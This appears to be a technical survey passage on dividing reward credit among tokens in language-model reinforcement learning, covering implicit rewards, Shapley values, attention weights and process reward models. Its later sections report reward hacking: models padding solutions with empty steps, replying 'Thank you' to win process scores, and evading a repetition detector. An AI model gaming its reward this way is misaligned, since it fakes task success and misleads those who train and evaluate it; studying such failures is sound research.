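*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to problems with checkable answers. Its method, PRIME, keeps updating an implicit process reward model while the policy trains, using the policy's latest solutions and whether their answers were right. Each token's weight combines the implicit rewards with the result of the whole solution, both measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey). Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1 percent on reasoning benchmarks over the fine-tuned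 model they started from. That gain includes what the model learned from the final answers, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of token credit.

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), or SPRO, uses the policy's own log-ratios instead of a separate reward model. It relies on a result by Rafailov and colleagues that every language model is optimal for some reward. That includes badly trained models, so the result can't establish that the reward is the one people wanted. SPRO's process rewards start at zero and grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. A token therefore gets credit for becoming more probable, whether or not it improved the response.

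Other methods use larger units. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes one log-ratio for each complete action of an agent, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives credit to whole conversational turns, and notes that token-level implicit rewards often generalize poorly. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) instead adds a token-level risk score to DPO's loss. It interprets a token's log-ratio only as a measure of how far the trained model has deviated from the reference at that point.

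*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same models and data. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The last row is the paper's own method, which trains the log-ratios on prefixes.

| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
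| GRPO with final answers only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO plus log-ratios from DPO | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| SPRO | 15.3 | 35.3 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| GRPO plus prefix-trained log-ratios | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

PRIME did better than plain GRPO on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. Most differences are about a point, so the benefit of adding log-ratio credit seems small and dependent on the model.

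### Same meaning, different words

Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which compute a score from the network's internal state at the end of the response. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same preferences with the same loss. In a simple test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses were four ways of agreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The ordinary models also ranked paraphrases of those responses correctly every time, but the implicit ones did so only 2 percent of the time.

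An implicit model can do worse than guessing because probabilities add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word, less probability is left for "Sure" and other ways to agree. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that raising the reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning, especially if the two use different words that are likely in the same place. The requirement that probabilities add up to one makes the split unique in theory, but it also makes the split depend on wording, so "Yes" gets credit and "Sure" gets blame even though a reader would treat them alike.

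They also ran larger tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs each kind of reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
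| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row favors implicit models, which did much better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why. All these tests concern complete responses, but a response's implicit reward is the sum of its token credits, so if the sum changes with the wording, the credits must too.

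### Checking the credit against errors and completions

Zhang treats log-ratios as model-dependent proxies unless they have been calibrated against actual continuations or interventions. The original evidence was much weaker than such a calibration. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. They present this as a qualitative sign that calls for larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) showed token rewards for another pair of responses and concluded that DPO's were imprecise, so examples alone won't settle whether DPO assigns token credit accurately.

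Gao and colleagues ran a larger test on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution. They compared log-ratios trained with DPO, log-ratios trained on final answers as Yuan and colleagues proposed, and their own version. The scores are average F1:

| Base model | DPO | Final answers | Prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
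| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The low scores of the first two methods are unsurprising, since a soft value isn't meant to grade whether a step is correct. But the third method also learns only from final answers, so its lead suggests that the other two have a further problem. Gao and colleagues think the problem is that training the first two methods constrains only the total for a complete solution. When they used the same models to choose among complete solutions in a familiar format, the three methods scored 46.7, 46.7 and 46.8 percent with the 8-billion-parameter model. ProcessBench solutions have an unfamiliar format, which may expose a poor division of the total among steps.

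Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it on every prefix, so that the average log-ratio per token up to that point predicts whether the solution will succeed. Each prefix therefore gets the label of its whole solution, as in the prefix scores that Rashid and colleagues learned from preferences. Gao and colleagues don't object to log-ratios in themselves, but they want training to give the score of an unfinished solution a definite meaning.

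They also compared their credits directly with completions. For 500 mathematics problems, they stopped a solution at a random point, took the five most probable next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. The prefix values predicted success moderately well. When a successful and an unsuccessful branch were picked at random, the successful one had the higher value 64 percent of the time. But the correlation between a single token's credit and the outcome was only 0.0226.

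The test was too small to show much. The typical credit in a 500-token response is at most about 0.022, while a single right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, so even perfect credits would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with the outcomes. With 2,500 branches, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the result of 0.0226 is compatible with both perfect credit and pure noise. Gao and colleagues describe their token credits as a local signal that steers the policy toward continuations the reward model favors, and don't claim that the credits estimate the effect on the final result.

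## How can a reward model's score be spread over the parts of a response?

Developers can start from a reward model's score for a finished response instead of using DPO's log-ratios. If a response scores 0.9, they could try to divide the 0.9 among its tokens without sampling any completions. Researchers have tried this with attention weights, cooperative game theory, edited responses and scores for unfinished text. The methods differ in whether the parts' credits add up to the score, whether later text can change a part's credit, and whether the reward model was trained on the kind of input it has to score.

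### Differences between predictions

The idea is older than preference training for language models. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, tried to move delayed rewards closer to the actions that earned them. They train a network to predict, at every step, the total reward of the whole episode. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the step receives

$$h_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

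A final correction, the actual reward minus the sum of these differences, makes the total exact.

They call such a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of future rewards is always zero. They prove that each step must then receive, on average, the change in action value since the previous step. In text, a token's action value is the value of the prefix it creates, so the optimal redistribution is the same as win probability added.

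An accurate final prediction doesn't guarantee this split. If later states still show the effects of earlier actions, the network can base its prediction on those states without learning that the earlier actions mattered. Text has the same problem, since every prefix contains the whole history. To avoid it, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the changes between consecutive states. Prediction errors can also assign credit to steps where nothing happened. To reduce this false credit, the team used a network with memory, whose errors at neighboring steps tend to cancel.

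In one task used to test RUDDER, the first two of 20 moves determine the score. The right moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any others earn 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task much faster than the standard methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO led to faster learning in 32 and higher final scores in 29. Chance alone would give higher final scores in about 26, though the gains were large in selected games with long delays.

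Later methods divide the total differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that fits step rewards by least squares so that their sum matches the total, and another that gives every step an equal share.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply prediction differences to language models without training a new network. They have the reward model compute a score at every token instead of only the last, and use the differences as rewards:

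$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

These add up to $R(x,y) - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the score of the prompt alone. The paper also says the sum equals the original score, which is true only if the prompt scores zero. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of responses to the same prompt, because $R(x)$ is the same for all of them.

The larger problem is that RUDDER's network learns to make a prediction at every step, whereas an ordinary reward model learns only from complete responses. Rashid and colleagues proved that such a model's scores for prefixes can be arbitrary. Suppose it scores the bare prompt 0 and any unfinished joke 0.1, because the text looks broken. Both setups then get 0.1 in credit, and the matching ending gets 0.8, mostly for finishing the joke.

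Li and colleagues trained three language models on Nectar, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the ones the same models gave before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
| LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
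| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

RED raised the reward model's score every time, but the margin of wins over losses in GPT-4's judgments improved clearly only for the oldest model, LLaMA. The margin rose from 12.5 to 13 points for LLaMA3 and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5.

### Attention weights

A reward model's internal state at the last token combines information from all the tokens before it. The weights in this combination, called attention weights, are available at no extra cost. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the weights from the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescaled to add up to 1 over the response. Token $t$ then receives

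$$r_t = \alpha_t\,R(x,y).$$

Credits based on attention weights add up to the score, and the reward model only has to process complete responses, as it did in training. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total. If a good answer contains one false sentence, that sentence is rewarded too, and heavily if the reward model gave its tokens large attention weights. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

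They compared their method with PPO that gives the whole reward at the end, and with an even split over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Attention weights | All at the end | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

The attention weights clearly helped with film reviews, but in dialogue the even split achieved most of the gain, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's dialogue answers to those of ordinary PPO 69 percent of the time, but Chan and colleagues do not report this comparison for the even split. When Li and colleagues tried attention weights on Nectar, they did worse than ordinary PPO, with reward scores of −0.43 for LLaMA and 2.48 for LLaMA3.

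Chan and colleagues treat their rewards as potential-based shaping to prove that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The proof requires a potential that depends only on the prefix, but theirs depends on the finished response. The prefix determines the finished response only if the model always picks its most probable token, and during training the model samples instead. The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason: every response keeps the same total reward.

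But an algorithm that uses these rewards may still learn the wrong thing. When PPO computes a token's weight, it leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens, which is harmless only if the token can't change those rewards. Suppose that, for the joke with the plain setup, the reward model attends only to the setup when the ending is plain, and only to the ending when it is the matching one. The plain ending then earns 0 and the matching ending earns 0.3, so PPO would favor the matching ending, although the joke wins 30 percent of the time with it and 50 percent with the plain one. With the plain ending, the 0.5 goes to the setup, where PPO doesn't count it when adjusting the ending. The same can happen with any method in which later text changes the credit of earlier text.

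### Rewrites and edits

Another approach is to ask a language model how it would improve the response. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show a model the finished answer with two different instructions. One asks for a similar but better answer, the other for a similar but worse one. If a token of the original answer has probability $p$ under the first instruction and $q$ under the second, its reward is

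$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{q}\right) - \frac12 = \frac{p}{p+q} - \frac12.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, for example, the reward is 0.25. A token that both rewrites would copy gets about 0. Since the instructions include the whole answer, a token's reward can depend on what comes after it.

The reward model only selects the best and worst of five responses as a training pair for DPO; it doesn't produce these token rewards. Because their sum may not agree with the preference, Zhou and colleagues don't treat them as a split of the response's score. Instead, they add a term to DPO's loss that makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable, while the ordinary loss still enforces the preference between the complete responses.

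With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0 to 50.8 percent, and the win rate on the harder Arena-Hard from 35.9 to 40.3 percent. With Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points. Using DPO's log-ratios as the token rewards gave Llama 49.8 and 36.9 percent. There is much less evidence that individual tokens got the right credit. In three examples, the new model's log-ratios had the right sign where DPO's did not, and Zhou and colleagues say that no benchmark existed for a quantitative test.

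In *TLCR* (2024), a stronger language model revises a response, and a program finds the smallest set of changes that turns the original into the revision. These changes determine each token's label, and a second network, called a discriminator, learns to predict the labels. The discriminator's confidence becomes the token's reward, so a clear mistake can receive a larger penalty than a doubtful one.

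Editing a response is a sensible way to find a wrong date, but it can't determine which part is at fault when two parts don't fit together. For example, a joke with an unusual setup and a plain ending might have a win probability of 0.3. Changing the ending raises it to 0.9, and changing the setup raises it to 0.5. An editor who wants the best joke will change the ending and so assign the blame there, while one who wants to keep the ending will change the setup and blame that instead.

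### Sentences before tokens

A single token may be too small a unit to reward. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score short, semantically complete segments, and reports competitive results on three chat benchmarks. The reward model can learn from ordinary preferences between complete responses, so nobody has to label segments. But these preferences constrain only the response's total score, not how the model divides it among the segments.

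Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing a noisy score too finely amplifies the noise. People usually judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate at the level of sentences. The method therefore divides the score among the sentences first.

To measure a sentence's influence, it deletes one word, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and scores the response again. It does this up to three times per sentence. A regression then finds a vector $v_i$ that relates changes in the sentence's embedding, which is a numerical representation of its meaning, to changes in the score. The sentences' shares come from a formula based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how people divide a joint gain:

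$$u_i = \Big\langle v_i, \sum_j \beta_j v_j \Big\rangle, \qquad u_i\beta_i = 1, \qquad r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y).$$

When the vectors are at right angles to one another, $u_i$ is the length of $v_i$. Two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 get three quarters and one quarter of the score. But reversing a vector doesn't change its length, so a sentence whose words lower the score gets the same share as one whose words raise it by the same amount.

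A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. This network trains during reinforcement learning, on the same loss as the policy. Taken literally, that loss is lowest when the most weight in good responses goes to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability. Those tokens can have only a small effect on the win probability.

In practice, the method only adjusts the weights that PPO would have used anyway. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, each token gets

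$$A_t = A\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big],$$

where $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Every token keeps the sign of $A$. Because of the clipping, the weights don't necessarily average to $A$ either, so the exact total holds only in the idealized version.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Their model won about 53 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5 percent, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It won 51.5 percent and lost 38.0 percent against a model trained using attention weights.

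They also tested each stage alone. Under aggressive training settings, the token-only version was less stable early on, as they had predicted. The results for final quality are less clear. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method had a larger lead over the sentence-only version (54.5 to 35.4 percent) than over the token-only version (about 48.6 to 41.6 percent). With a reward model as the judge, the lead over the token-only version was larger.

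### A correct total is not enough

| Method | What the parts add up to | Can later text change a part's credit? | What the scoring model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | The actual total, after a correction | No | Unfinished episodes, as in its training |
| RED | The score minus the prompt's score | No | Unfinished responses, unlike its training |
| Attention weights | The score | Yes | Complete responses, as in its training |
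| T-REG | Nothing in particular | Yes | The answer inside an instruction to rewrite it |
| S2T-RLHF | The score, before clipping | Yes | Responses with a word missing |

Adding up to the right total is the easiest of these properties to achieve, since even credits based on comma counts can do it. Li and colleagues tested how much the split itself matters for training. They added random noise to every token's reward except the last, with the same standard deviation as the rewards within the response, and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Training on these rewards still gave better results than ordinary PPO. They see this as a strength of the method, since the redistribution doesn't have to be optimal. But it also makes better training results weak evidence that a particular token deserved its credit.

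### Parts that work only together

Credit for the joke is difficult to divide because neither of its unusual parts works without the other. The baseline is the plain joke, which has a win probability of 0.5. Replacing only the setup or only the ending with its unusual version lowers that probability by 0.2, but replacing both raises it by 0.4. If we replace the setup first, the setup gets −0.2 and the ending gets 0.6. If we replace the ending first, the ending gets −0.2 and the setup gets 0.6.

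The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is the average over these orders, so each part gets $(-0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2$. In general, if $N$ is a set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is what a subset $S$ achieves compared with the baseline, part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

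- Efficiency: the credits add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference to every subset get equal credit.
- Null player: a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two scores, a part's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

The equal split of the joke's score follows from symmetry and efficiency. In a joke with a plain setup and a matching ending, the setup is the same as in the baseline, so the setup gets 0 and the ending gets −0.2.

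*SCAR* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide a reward model's score among segments of a response. It presents this as a principled alternative to attention weights, which it describes as a heuristic. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of parts, which means 1,024 scores for ten segments, but a 151-digit number of scores for 500 separate tokens. A common approximation averages each part's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the parts can be added. Each order requires only one new score per part.

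In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with *SCAR* came closest to their own. Their model won by about 48.1 to 43.1 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by about 45.8 to 44.1 percent with the reward model as the judge. It beat the model trained with attention weights by wider margins. Chen and colleagues also caution that Shapley credits can pass on the reward model's noise, because each credit is computed from that model's scores.

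The axioms make the split unique only after someone has chosen the parts and the baseline. Suppose the unusual setup is two sentences, each treated as a part, and any mixture of plain and unusual parts still wins 30 percent of the time. There are now three parts that work only together, so each gets $0.4/3 \approx 0.13$. The setup as a whole gets 0.27 instead of 0.2, although the joke hasn't changed. Win probability added doesn't have this problem, because a segment's credit is always the sum of its tokens' credits.

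Deleting parts is easier than replacing them, because nobody has to write a plain version, but it can produce nonsense. Suppose the reward model gives 0.05 to the setup without an ending, 0.1 to the ending without a setup, and 0 to an empty response. The Shapley values are then 0.425 for the setup and 0.475 for the ending. These values mostly reflect that a whole joke is better than half a joke, and they rely on scores for broken text, which is rare in a reward model's training data. Replacing parts keeps the text readable, but the credit then depends on the choice of replacement.

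Another objection is that a model writes text in only one order, while half the orders in the average add the ending before the setup. If we keep only the model's order, the setup gets −0.2 and the ending 0.6. Win probability added gives the same values for a writer who always continues with a plain ending.

How serious the objection is depends on what the credit is for. A judge reads the finished joke, so someone who wants to explain the verdict can reasonably treat both parts alike. Training, however, adjusts how the model chooses a setup, and the model makes that choice before any ending exists. The unusual setup's Shapley value is 0.2 if the matching ending follows and −0.2 if a plain one does, so it also depends on a choice the model hasn't made yet. PPO would again miss part of the ending's effect, because after the unusual setup, the matching ending makes the score 0.6 higher than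 the plain one does but gets only 0.2 more credit.

### Credit among teammates

Sports analysts face a similar problem when they divide credit among players. A basketball player's plus-minus is the points the team scores minus the points it concedes while the player is on the court. The measure also rewards weak players who share the court with strong ones. Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct for this with a regression that gives every player a fixed value and predicts the score margin from the sum of the values on each side.

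If two teammates always play together, the regression can't separate them. Suppose their team does 6 points better per 100 possessions with both on the court than with neither. Values of 3 and 3 fit the data perfectly, and so do 10 and −4. Analysts often add a penalty for large values, which selects the equal split. The result looks like the Shapley value for the joke, but that value relies on knowing what each part does alone. Nobody has observed either player without the other, so their equal split comes only from the penalty.

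More games in which the players appear apart would help, but only if fixed values describe the players well. Radke and Orchard (2023), in *Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics*, point out that what players can do often depends directly on their teammates. An additive regression would fail for a passer and a finisher who are valuable only together, just as fixed worths failed for the joke.

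Baseball allows a better way to divide credit between the pitcher and the fielders, because the ball is in the air between their contributions. Suppose a catch would raise the team's win probability by 0.03, a hit would lower it by 0.05, and average fielders catch this kind of ball 70 percent of the time. Once the batter has hit the ball, the expected change in win probability is $0.7 \times 0.03 - 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.006$. The pitcher gets 0.006, and a fielder who makes the catch gets the remaining 0.024. This method still subtracts the win probability before each step from the one after it, but it adds a state for the ball in the air, which requires an assumption about how often average fielders make the catch.

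Some contributions don't appear in the data. Event data record passes, shots and tackles, but not where the other players were. In 2019 the defender Virgil van Dijk came second in the vote for the Ballon d'Or, soccer's most prestigious individual award. Bischofberger, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Blame is easier than praise* that he ranked only in the 11th percentile for tackles that season and the 19th for interceptions. When a defender is well placed, the opponent doesn't attempt the pass, so the defender may not need to tackle.

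They therefore start from the opponents' passes and value each one by the change in expected threat. Defenders within about five meters of the passer get credit or blame according to how close they are. For dangerous completed passes, defenders near the receiver or the path of the ball are also included. These shares don't add up to the value of the pass. If two defenders each have a closeness of 0.8, their shares total 1.6 times the pass's value, and if no defender is nearby, nobody gets any blame.

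This would let a defender escape blame by being out of position. A second version therefore assigns blame by each role's average involvement in that type of pass, wherever the player stands. Kylian Mbappé, who did little defending at the 2022 World Cup, ranked as the third-best defending winger by closeness but the third-worst by role.

Bischofberger and colleagues had no true values to compare their metrics against, so they used central defenders' market values and FIFA video game ratings as benchmarks. Blame for dangerous passes agreed with these benchmarks much better than credit for stopping them. One reason may be that defenders in weak teams face more passes and so collect more blame per match. Blame per pass faced, which corrects for this, agreed with the benchmarks much less. In the men's German third division, where the teams are more evenly matched, the new metrics were hardly better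 than counting interceptions.

Even with data on every player's position, the value assigned to each player's movement depends on how the players are assumed to affect one another. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* compared two ways of valuing movement away from the ball, using the same matches and the same description of the game. A model that valued each player independently rated running forward as best in 99 percent of situations, while a model that treated the players' decisions as linked rated no direction as best in more than 18 percent.

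A judge may prefer a response for what it leaves out, such as a false explanation or an unnecessary warning. Attention weights and Shapley values divide the score among the parts that are present, so they can't credit an omission separately. Win probability added can credit the token that the model wrote in place of the omitted text. In the answer "Clearly not.", the full stop received 0.1 because it ended the response before the model could add a wrong explanation.

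## What happens when a model is trained on this credit?

Developers can use a token's credit as the weight on that token's update, or they can use it as a reward and let the training algorithm compute the weights. Researchers call both methods credit assignment, but numbers that work well as weights can ruin a model when used as rewards.

### Weights and rewards

In the policy gradient, a weight affects only its own token. If the credit $c_t$ is the weight, a token with positive credit becomes more likely after its prefix, and the weights of earlier tokens stay the same. If $c_t$ is a reward, the algorithm first adds up all the credit from that token onward,

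$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} c_k,$$

and then subtracts a baseline. A reward at the tenth step therefore also raises the weights of the nine steps before it. Some of those steps may have done nothing except postpone the answer.

Training on $G_t$ gives the same expected update as training on $c_t$ alone if the credits are exact changes in the current policy's win probability. This follows from the baseline identity, because $G_t$ is then the final score minus the value of the prefix. Other kinds of credit can give very different updates, so Zhang asks researchers to state whether their credit enters training through the reward, the advantage or the loss weight.

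### Three steps and a detour

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. Its chance of success is 0.5 at the start, then 0.6, 0.8 and 1 after the first, second and third steps. The table compares this solution with two longer ones under three ways of rewarding steps.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Pay the change | Pay only the gains | Pay the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
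| Three steps | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| With a slip and its correction | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| With two restatements and a wrong answer | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

If each step's credit is the change in value, the slip gets −0.4 and the correction gets +0.4, so the detour adds nothing to the total. Using the value itself as credit makes the detour add 1.2, and even the wrong answer gets more total credit than the short correct one. Giving credit only for increases in value also rewards the detour, because the slip gets 0 and the correction still gets +0.4.

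A program that is rewarded for progress but not penalized for losing it can learn to repeat the same progress over and over. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and collected the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that aren't differences in a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state.

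The cancellation doesn't require accurate values, as long as the last step settles the difference with the actual result.

### Padding

Process reward models usually give each step a score instead of a change in value, and the standard way to train on these scores is to add them up. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The process reward model learned from completions, with hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*. A correct final answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its score, which was at most 1. Six steps that each scored 0.9 therefore added 5.4, more than a correct answer did.

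The model began to write more and more steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with the step "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. The step "Establish formula" scored 0.96, although it contained no formula. Later steps were nonsense and scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they still raised the total, which came to about 146.

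The high scores may be accurate. A completer can still solve the problem after a step that only announces a plan, so the chance of success is as high as it was before that step. The error is to reward the model for that same chance again at every step.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Final answer only | 30.6 |
| Final answer and an outcome reward model | 30.6 |
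| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3 |
| Final answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7 |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

The figure for summed scores was measured after the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. The outcome reward model, which predicts whether an answer is correct, made no difference. This is unsurprising, since the correct answers were already available during training.

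Gao and colleagues propose two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can be penalized but not rewarded. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no process reward and the step before it keeps its full score.

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the first three score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. Delta gives the four steps rewards of 0.7, −0.6, 0.8 and 0. The good third step lowers the second step's reward, but the sums of the rewards from each step onward are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Each of the first three steps therefore ends up with its own score, unaffected by later steps, so Delta in effect uses the scores as weights. The rewards for the whole solution add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

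A simpler fix would be to subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Gao and colleagues tested this on correct solutions they had padded with nonsense or repetition. The padded versions could still score higher than the originals, because any step that scores more than the penalty still raises the total.

### Taking the minimum

Padding also occurs with process reward models that don't learn from completions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on people's judgments of whether each step was correct. It was good at finding errors, with an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench. But when they used its summed scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent.

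The process reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach the problem. Steps that carried out a calculation scored badly when they were wrong. The language model therefore learned to discuss problems without solving them.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so the worst step determines the solution's value. The table shows how this changes each step's return, the total reward from that step onward.

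| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Conclusion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the sum, the plan gets the highest return, and even the wrong calculation gets a positive one. Another planning step would add 0.8 to the sum but nothing to the minimum. With the minimum, steps after the worst one get a return of zero because they can't change it.

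Developers can get almost the same result without changing the training algorithm by transforming the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$, which turns the three scores above into about 0, −0.5 and 0.

They trained three models on about 8,000 problems. One version received only process rewards, another only a reward for correct final answers, and a third received process rewards for all problems and answer rewards for a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run:

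| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Minimum step score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best each time, but its five-point lead over final answers with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from one small benchmark. AMC23 has only 40 competition questions, and accuracy there rose from 60 to 82.5 percent, which accounts for about 4.5 of the five points. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference is less than one point.

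Process rewards also brought the models to the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30 percent of the training steps. They took more than 30 percent of the computation, because a second network has to score every solution, and developers first have to train that network on a large set of human labels.

### Stopping early

The minimum prevented the early collapse but not all exploitation. In the runs with only process rewards, the process reward eventually rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, at step 270 for one model. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to any later text. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score.

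The minimum may also encourage short responses, since another step can lower it but never raise it. Clip has the same drawback. Summing step rewards encourages too many steps when the scores are positive and too few when they are negative, while using changes in value as rewards encourages neither.

In another experiment, the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step because the baseline subtracted an average reward at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. A baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps fixed this.

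Correct answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent the empty replies. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in this mixed setup, training was stable for only 360 steps. At step 361, the model started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and at step 365 training collapsed. Marking such solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

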